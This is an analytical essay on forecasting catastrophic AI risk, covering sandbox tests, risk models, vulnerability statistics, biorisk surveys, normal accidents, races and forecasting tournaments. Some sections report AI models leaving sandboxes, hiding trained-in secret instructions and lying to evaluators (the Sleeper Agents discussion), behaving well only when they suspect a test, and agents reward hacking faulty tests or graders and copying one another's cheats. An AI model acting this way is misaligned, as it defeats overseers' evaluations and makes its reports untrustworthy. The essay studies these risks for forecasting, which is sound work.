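Tests of AI models can provide frequencies. For example, testers might put a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and find that it uses files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, compared with 40% for an older model.

Neither rate would make misbehaviour a probable event in Aristotle's sense, since even the older model stayed inside the sandbox in most scenarios. But 40% is too high a rate for coincidence. It may reflect a tendency that something usually blocks, as squirrels and rot stop most acorns from becoming oaks. The 3% rate also matters when a model has many opportunities, because the chance of at least one such incident in 50 independent scenarios is about 78%.

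Such figures wouldn't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, where tasks and safeguards would differ. The rate can also change from one model to the next. In this example, a prediction of the newer model's rate based on the older model's would be about thirteen times too high. Leibniz's worry about new diseases applies even more strongly to AI, because new models appear much more often than new diseases.

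Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. MIRI cites "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 experiment at Anthropic, in which a model given secret instructions in training hid them during evaluations. The model also reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie to its evaluators to make its release more likely. MIRI expects more capable systems to be better at this.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 cases, suspects a test in 960 of them, and behaves perfectly in those 960. If it misbehaves in 30 of the other 40, its overall rate of misbehavior is only 3%, but its rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 75%. Another model with the same overall rate might suspect a test just as often but behave as it would have anyway. Evaluators can't tell from a low overall rate which kind of model they have.

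Better results would still change some critics' estimates. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one sceptic of current safety plans says that failure rates near zero would make the case for those plans more plausible, though probably not enough to change their overall view. But if a model almost always suspects a test, even a rate of zero would mainly show how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching.

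## Deliberate misuse, and what can be learned from rates

Deliberate misuse of AI has precedents that loss of control lacks. People have attacked one another's computers for decades, and a few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with germs. A forecaster can therefore find rates for some of the early steps toward a catastrophe, but not for the catastrophe itself, because no such attack has killed anything close to a tenth of humanity.

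An attack that does what the attacker planned is not a chance event in Aristotle's sense, because the plan is its cause in its own right. Whether it is a probable event depends on the attack. Over a year, successful computer break-ins are at least as dependable as summer heat. Most single attempts fail, but a competent hacker's plan works unless something interferes, just as an acorn grows into an oak. Nobody knows whether any group's plan to kill hundreds of millions of people would work even without interference, so we have no good grounds to call that result probable. It could also come about by accident. Someone who means to kill a few hundred people might start an epidemic that kills millions, and most of those deaths would have an accidental cause.

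### How a risk model is built

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. Its engineers broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call the study the first large-scale use of these methods on a complex engineered system.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers do something similar. The modeller first writes a scenario, a chain of steps from the hazard to the harm. The modeller then gives each step a rate from records, or a probability from experts if there are no records, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The modeller also estimates how severe the harm would be and gives every number a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation,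 a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to find the range of the result.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The harm is an attack with an AI-assisted weapon that kills about 100,000 people.

| Input (invented) | Best estimate | Range | Attacks per year if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 5 to 20 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
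| The attackers get the AI help they need | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| They then complete the weapon | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.0002 to 0.02 |
| The weapon then works on a large scale | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.001 to 0.004 |

The best estimates give 10 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 attacks per year, or one in 500 years. Three of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the third in the table by a factor of 10. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then the result could be wrong by a factor of 10^w, where

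w = √(3 × (log₁₀ 2)² + (log₁₀ 10)²) ≈ 1.13.

That is a factor of about 13, so the range runs from one attack in 6,700 years to one in 37.

Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how often attackers complete the weapon. Knowing that rate exactly would narrow the range to between one attack in 1,700 years and one in 150. The number of groups trying is the easiest of the four inputs to count, but an exact count would barely improve the forecast, which would still range from one attack in 6,100 years to one in 41.

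Severity can matter even more. At 100,000 deaths per attack, the best estimate is 200 expected deaths per year. If one in 1,000 of these attacks killed 800 million people, those rare attacks would add 1,600 expected deaths per year, eight times as many as all the others. The model's result would then depend mainly on the one-in-1,000 figure, for which nobody has any data.

Touzet and colleagues point out that published estimates of AI risk mostly measure what models can do. They regard a capability score as only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out how attackers behave and which targets they choose. In the invented example, even a perfect test of the AI model would help with only some of the steps. Published scenarios don't usually cover the whole chain either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations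 do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, explain why methods from other fields fit AI poorly. Nuclear engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that people use in open-ended ways. The main methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. Bayesian networks, which map how each step depends on the others, can take in new evidence, but they need well-calibrated numbers from experts, which are hard to get. Jackson and colleagues also describe a method that gives broad bands of risk with the assumptions written out. This seems more honest than giving a single figure when an important input is a guess.

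### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the kind of misuse with the most data. Security researchers record software flaws in a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. By mid-November 2026 the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports the firm's view that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. Attackers use very few of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

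This looks like the kind of stable frequency that annuity sellers relied on, but it has been stable only recently. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) gives VulnCheck's figure for the second half of 2023 as 2.7%. The firm counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026), or about 1.8% of the flaws registered that year. The share has fallen since then even though the number of exploited flaws has risen.

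The 1.4% is VulnCheck's count of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period, divided by the number registered in that period. It also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw, because they often do so months or years after someone registers it. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately does not divide one count by the other, on the grounds that more organisations can now register flaws, so the total can grow without any change in what attackers do. The count of exploited flaws also varies by source. VulnCheck found 495 in the first half of 2026, while Google's researchers found 141 in the first eight months, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

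A forecaster using these figures has to decide whether attackers exploit a fixed share of flaws, so that twice as many flaws will mean twice as many exploited ones, or can only handle a certain number, so that extra flaws will make little difference. Garrity found some support for the second view, because attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as before the surge. But Cornelißen's 1,363 is 868 more than VulnCheck's total for the first half of the year. If the firm counted both the same way, attackers exploited many more flaws after June, which fits the first view better.

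The total number of flaws has also been hard to forecast. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a nonprofit that forecasts it every year, predicted 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673 (*FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). In June it raised its forecast to about 66,000. The forecasters attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to worse software (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026).

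Even the June forecast was far too low. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of the year, so about 40,000 more appeared in the next two and a half months. At that pace the year will end with roughly 125,000, above the top of FIRST's interval. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was 49,972, which was 28 below the top of that year's range. One total just under the upper limit and another on course to exceed it suggest that the forecasters relied too much on the past.

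So far, attackers have exploited flaws found with AI at about the same rate as flaws in general. Of the 1,061 flaws Garrity traced to researchers using AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest". But his sample contains only reported flaws, so a flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret won't appear in it until someone notices the attack.

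### From small attacks to large ones

These counts do not measure harm, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it to deface one website or to shut down a hundred hospitals. A third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data for early 2026 were in content management systems, the software used to run websites. Data like this is a poor guide to how often someone will cause a nationwide blackout.

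Small events can be a good guide to large ones when the same process produces both. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional point of magnitude, so seismologists can use the number of small earthquakes in a region to estimate how often large ones will occur. The losses from cyberattacks might follow a similar pattern, called a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^α,

where X is the loss from one attack, m is the smallest loss in the records, and α describes how quickly larger losses become rarer.

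Even then, the estimate for the largest attacks would be very uncertain. If researchers had records of 100 attacks that each cost at least $1 million, and estimated α at 1, the standard error would be α/√100, or 0.1, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. An attack costing $1 trillion would cost a million times the $1 million minimum. With α at 1, one attack in a million would be that costly. With α at 0.8 it would be one in 63,000, and with α at 1.2, one in 16 million. The same 100 records are therefore compatible with estimates that differ by a factor of 250.

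The pattern may also not hold for the largest attacks. Most criminals want money and have little to gain from destroying the economy they steal from, so catastrophic attacks may be rarer than the pattern suggests. They could also be more common, for example if AI lets one attacker strike thousands of targets at once through a shared flaw. Touzet and colleagues mention sparse data and "heavy tails" as reasons to keep revising any risk model. Heavy tails mean that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

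A sudden rise in small attacks would still be a useful warning, since it might show that attackers had gained new abilities. A steady rate is much less reassuring, because few of the people behind these attacks are trying to cause a catastrophe.

### Biological misuse

Biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly any record to extrapolate from. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. But weak evidence for a danger does not make it improbable. Other researchers asked forecasters for numerical estimates.

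Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that would change if AI gained various abilities. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

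Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The two medians also imply that the experts thought it unlikely to happen soon. If E is the epidemic and C is AI passing the test by the time the question specified, then

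P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

Someone who held both median views, 0.3% for P(E) and 1.5% for P(E | C), could give C a probability of at most 20%, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%.

A later survey doesn't support a current forecast of 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters and experts some time after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test. The participants' median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different participants, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, either the first group overestimated how much passing the test raised the risk, or the second underestimated it.

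The later survey was mainly meant to predict the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to succeed. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI did. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

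So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. That is good evidence for Touzet and colleagues' view that a capability score is only an input. But the experiment's percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

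The 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results lowered their median forecast for a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters had disagreed widely in the first round, when a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. They disagreed less the second time, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so this doesn't show that they had become more accurate.

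Parry and colleagues' figures include accidental releases from laboratories, so the forecast for deliberate attacks alone should be lower. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also be about 8,000 times as deadly as the outbreak in the question. It would take a very long time to find out whose numbers were better, because ten years without a large outbreak would favour a forecast of 0.3% per year over one of 1.5% by only about 1.13 to 1.

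The surveys may be more useful for comparing policies. In the first, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Someone who thinks both figures are far too high or too low could still agree that the two measures would remove about two thirds of the risk.

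Some of the forecasts can also be checked soon. The forecasters in the later survey expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the experiment in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

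## Accidents, races and gradual loss of influence as meetings of independent causes

An accident fits Aristotle's idea of chance better than an attack does, because nobody plans it. Aristotle required a chance event to be something that a person might have aimed at. An explosion on a ship meets this requirement, since a saboteur might aim at it, but in an accident it results from people and machines that were doing something else. Nobody intends the outcome of a race or of a gradual loss of human influence either, but the people who bring these outcomes about often act for the same reason, so the outcomes are less clearly coincidences.

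### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the meltdown to four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the core melted.

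Perrow classifies systems by two properties. In a complex system, one part can affect many others in ways the designers did not plan. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because people can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can teach an absent lecturer's class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expects small failures to combine into serious accidents mainly in such systems.

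*normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a collection of extracts from Perrow's book, includes the case of the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place. The gash happened to be beside the pump room, so oil seeped in, warmed up and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo tank and the engine room were unrelated except that they were close together. The accident fits Cournot's idea of chance as a meeting of independent causes.

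Perrow uses "normal" to mean that such accidents are inevitable in systems of this kind. He adds that the word is "not a statement of frequency", since it is normal for people to die but each person dies only once. An engineer might know that a plant will eventually have a serious accident without knowing which failures will combine to cause it.

A class of accidents can be probable while each accident in it is a chance event. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. If each pair has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of failing together in a harmful way, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 39%. With 2,000 parts there are almost two million pairs, and the chance rises to 86%. At that size an accident happens in most years, but nobody could have predicted which pair would cause it.

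The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and real rates are hard to find even for old technologies. The gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow notes that hundreds of plants could have caused a similar disaster, and that the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same potential. None of them led to one, because a disaster also requires the right wind, a population nearby and no warning. But if each release had a 16% chance of becoming a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 17 would pass without one. The record is therefore consistent with anything from almost no risk to a disaster about every seven years.

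Perrow acknowledges a weakness in his theory as a guide to catastrophe. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Rival theorists think that training and a strong safety culture can keep even complex systems reliable. Cooke, in an introduction to the study of disasters, reports that critics find Perrow's theory vague and hard to test. The theory also gives no dates, so its claim that an accident is inevitable is not a forecast.

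Still, the theory gives forecasters reason to distrust very low estimates. According to Perrow, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study found a core melt virtually impossible. Four years later, Three Mile Island's core partly melted. A model built from known failures leaves out combinations nobody has noticed. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding safeguards doesn't always help, because they make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident.

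*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of how AI could create such a system. If AI systems controlled the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on, one fault could have much wider consequences. But a theory about reactors and tankers doesn't automatically apply to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies it to a particular AI deployment has to show which parts would interact.

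According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. The accidents that still happen are therefore more likely to be ones that nobody predicted. Forecasters would also find it hard to build a good record of predicting particular accidents, because many of the accidents they predicted would be prevented.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

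The calculation with pairs of parts assumed that the pairs fail independently, but AI agents that read one another's work may not fail independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to pass a test. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

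In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results alone don't prove that agents copied their neighbours, because Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random. The team experiments are stronger evidence because in those Vaid changed only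 what the agents saw.

Copying like this can make a calculation based on independence badly wrong. Suppose a dangerous piece of code reaches the public only if three successive agents all cheat. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, this happens about once in 2,900 cases. If the first cheats 7% of the time and the other two, having seen the cheat accepted, each follow 94% of the time, it happens in about 6% of cases, roughly 180 times as often. Adding a fourth agent that copies at the same rate would barely reduce the risk.

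Cheating can also start without a researcher planting it. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. According to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026), about 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported it. This looks like Perrow's tight coupling, because a person checking the work once an hour could have missed the whole episode.

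Agents can fail together even if they don't imitate one another. Cooperative AI's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the possibility that agents that join in bad behaviour were already inclined towards it. Many agents are copies of one model, so they may share that inclination.

When agents copy one another or share a flaw, their failures are not a meeting of independent causes. If 80 of 256 agents cheat because one cheat tends to produce more, the spread of cheating isn't a coincidence, even if the first cheat was. The spread is therefore less like a chance event in Aristotle's sense and, in principle, easier to forecast, much as epidemiologists can forecast an outbreak once they know how quickly a disease spreads.

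So far the rate at which cheating spreads depends too much on the details to forecast. Without any cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. On the first problem, warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. A forecaster would need to know the model, the task and the instructions, and companies change all of them often.

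### Decisive and accumulative risk

An accident with AI would have to spread very widely to kill a tenth of humanity. But many smaller disruptions might gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this an accumulative risk. It distinguishes this from a decisive risk, which is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or its potential, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

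Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has destroyed much of the public's trust, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for criminals. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate and drift into war. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the same blackout.

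Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, so a critic might doubt that another collapse would be an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that a crisis can spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered from the pandemic.

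The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk to criticise the four-layer model of Cappelen and colleagues, in which humanity is safe if AI never becomes extremely powerful. She argues that less powerful systems could still cause an accumulative catastrophe if people used them throughout the economy, politics and the military without suitable safeguards. She compares decisive risk to nuclear war, which a few people could start on purpose, and accumulative risk to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes.

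The comparison with banks also weakens the hope that a frightening accident will lead people to ban dangerous AI. While banks slowly reduced their cash reserves, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures did not alarm regulators until the whole system was fragile.

Vredenburgh thinks careful reasoning may not lead to a ban either. Under a precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. If they apply it to one new AI system, they will usually allow the system, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits are large. If they apply it to all such systems together, they may forbid them, and the principle doesn't specify which way to apply it.

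The remaining hope is an accident severe enough to cause a ban but mild enough for humanity to survive. Vredenburgh argues that it would be wrong for regulators to deliberately allow one, because they would be using its victims as a mere means, and concludes that humanity's survival would then be largely a matter of luck. This would be luck in Aristotle's strict sense, because people could have chosen a ban in order to survive but would get it through an accident that nobody arranged.

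### Whether gradual change is easier to forecast

Gradual change leaves a trend, so forecasters can check their predictions as it happens, which they can't do for a sudden takeover. Suppose that computers make 10% of a bank's lending decisions without human review, and that the share rises by five percentage points a year. A forecaster can predict that it will reach 50% in eight years and check the prediction every year.

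No particular share of automated decisions marks the point where people lose their influence. Vredenburgh observes that the threshold is probably vague, so one more AI system never seems to make the difference. People's standards may also change. Cooke summarises Karin Kuhlemann's argument that in slow catastrophes people gradually, and often unconsciously, redefine what is normal. So two honest judges in 2050 could agree on all the statistics but disagree about whether humanity had lost control.

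Gradual loss of influence therefore fails the test's first question, about definition, unless someone defines it in advance. A forecaster could ask, for example, whether in 2040 any national government will be able to shut down its largest AI systems within a week without causing mass deaths. That question would have an answer, but it would differ somewhat from the one that originally worried people.

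If the change ends in a collapse, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, forecasters can define the event but may be unable to predict its date. Suppose a society suffers two serious shocks a year. While it is healthy, each shock has a 0.1% chance of bringing it down, so the risk is about 0.2% a year. If slow damage raises the chance to 20% per shock, the risk becomes 36% a year. A collapse within a few years is then probable, but which shock causes it is a matter of chance. Almost any other shock could have had the same effect, just as Aristotle's creditor could have gone to the market for almost any other reason and still met his debtor.

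The society had a 98% chance of surviving ten healthy years with 20 shocks, so a forecaster who relied on that record would badly underestimate the risk once the society was damaged. Central banks deal with a similar problem by using stress tests, in which they calculate what a sudden shock would do to a bank's finances. Vredenburgh recommends developing similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

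Kasirzadeh also wants people to monitor critical thresholds and warning signs, partly in answer to the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. Monitoring is worth starting for that reason, but she says it is still an open question how to identify the warning signs, so nobody can yet use them to forecast a collapse.

Gradual loss of influence fits Aristotle's class of chance events less well than accidents do. When companies hand over decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, they are all responding to the same pressure. If that pressure lasts, the handover is closer to a probable event.

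### Races and forecasts that change the outcome

A race can also have a dependable cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where all would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do. If the comparison is accurate, we should expect a race even without any coincidence.

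Companies do sometimes slow down, however. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach in 2026 forced the company to pause model training. Anthropic slowed down without such an incident. In September 2026 its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the events of recent months had convinced him that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and would extend the delay if necessary.

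In the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median delay of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so most of the six weeks isn't lost.

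Both could be right, since six weeks can matter a lot to a company's position in the race but very little to when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model from theft, the risk could fall by more than it would from a three-day delay alone.

The AI Futures Project has made similar estimates for stronger policies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean call their result a rough estimate, and Lifland describes his figures for waiting periods as medians of wide distributions.

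| Policy | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Companies wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Companies wait 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
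| The same 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Companies spend at most 15% of computing power on capabilities research from January 2027 | A rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself | About a year |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also found a delay of about four months. It used the AI Futures Project's own model, so it checks the calculation but not the model's assumptions.

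All of these are conditional forecasts, and they avoid a problem that affects forecasts of the final outcome. Governments and companies read forecasts about AI and may act on them, whereas a comet's path doesn't depend on what astronomers publish. Suppose a government will ban a dangerous technology if the published chance of catastrophe is above 10%, and that the chance is 20% without a ban and 1% with one. Then no single published number can be correct, because any number above 10% causes the ban, which lowers the chance to 1%, and any other number prevents the ban, which leaves the chance at 20%.

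A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose companies have a 90% chance of rushing if they think their rivals will probably rush, and a 10% chance otherwise. A trusted forecaster could then publish either 90% or 10% and be right. A confident prediction that every company in a race will cut corners may encourage them to do so.

In the first example, the forecaster can publish both conditional probabilities, 20% without a ban and 1% with one. Both remain correct whatever the government decides, and the government needs them to make that decision.

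Conditional forecasts can also mislead because people may choose a policy when the danger is already high. Suppose a fifth of possible futures are dangerous, with a 20% chance of catastrophe without a ban on the technology, and the rest are safer, with a 2% chance. A ban halves the risk in both, but governments adopt one in 80% of the dangerous futures and only 10% of the safer ones. Catastrophe then follows in 7% of the futures with a ban and about 3% of those without one, even though a ban reduces the risk in every future. A forecaster must therefore specify whether "if there is a ban" means learning that a government has chosen a ban or imposing one on the world as it is now.

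### Whether choice makes an outcome a matter of chance

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland doubts that this is possible without many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. Both think the risk depends on choices, but they disagree about which choices would be enough.

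A catastrophe can depend on people's choices without being a chance event in Aristotle's sense. The result of a choice is luck only when it comes about by coincidence, as the creditor's repayment did. The sea battle could go either way until the admirals decide, but if they decide to fight, it does not happen by accident.

Choice doesn't rule out a probability either. Insurers forecast how many people will drive carelessly next year, even though every careless driver could choose otherwise. A few companies and governments are harder to predict than millions of drivers, because there are fewer similar decisions to count and one leader's change of mind can matter a great deal. But their incentives and past behaviour still give a forecaster some evidence about what they will do.

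How much someone needs such a probability depends on whether the decision is theirs. A captain deciding whether to turn a ship needs to know what will happen in either case, and the chance that the captain will turn is no help. A passenger deciding whether to put on a life jacket does need to know that chance. Anthropic is like the captain when it decides about its own training, and like the passenger when it thinks about its competitors.

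## How well forecasters have predicted AI so far

People who don't control AI development have to rely on forecasts of it, so the accuracy of past forecasts matters. The record also helps show which of Aristotle's classes AI progress belongs to. If progress were due to chance, some forecasts would be too high and others too low, and forecasters couldn't improve by studying past mistakes. They should be able to improve if progress follows a tendency, as summer heat does, and they learn what it is.

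### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged the groups, and everyone debated and forecast again.

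Nobody can judge the accuracy of a forecast for 2100 until then, so for dates after 2030 the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, calls this reciprocal scoring. It gives people a reason to think hard, but it rewards them for knowing the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

In the AI questions, "catastrophe" meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant AI reducing the human population below 5,000.

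| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats.

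The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

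However, broader surveys suggest that many other AI researchers are concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes from AI a probability above 10%. The paper's own survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

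Estimates of very small risks also depend on how researchers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view.

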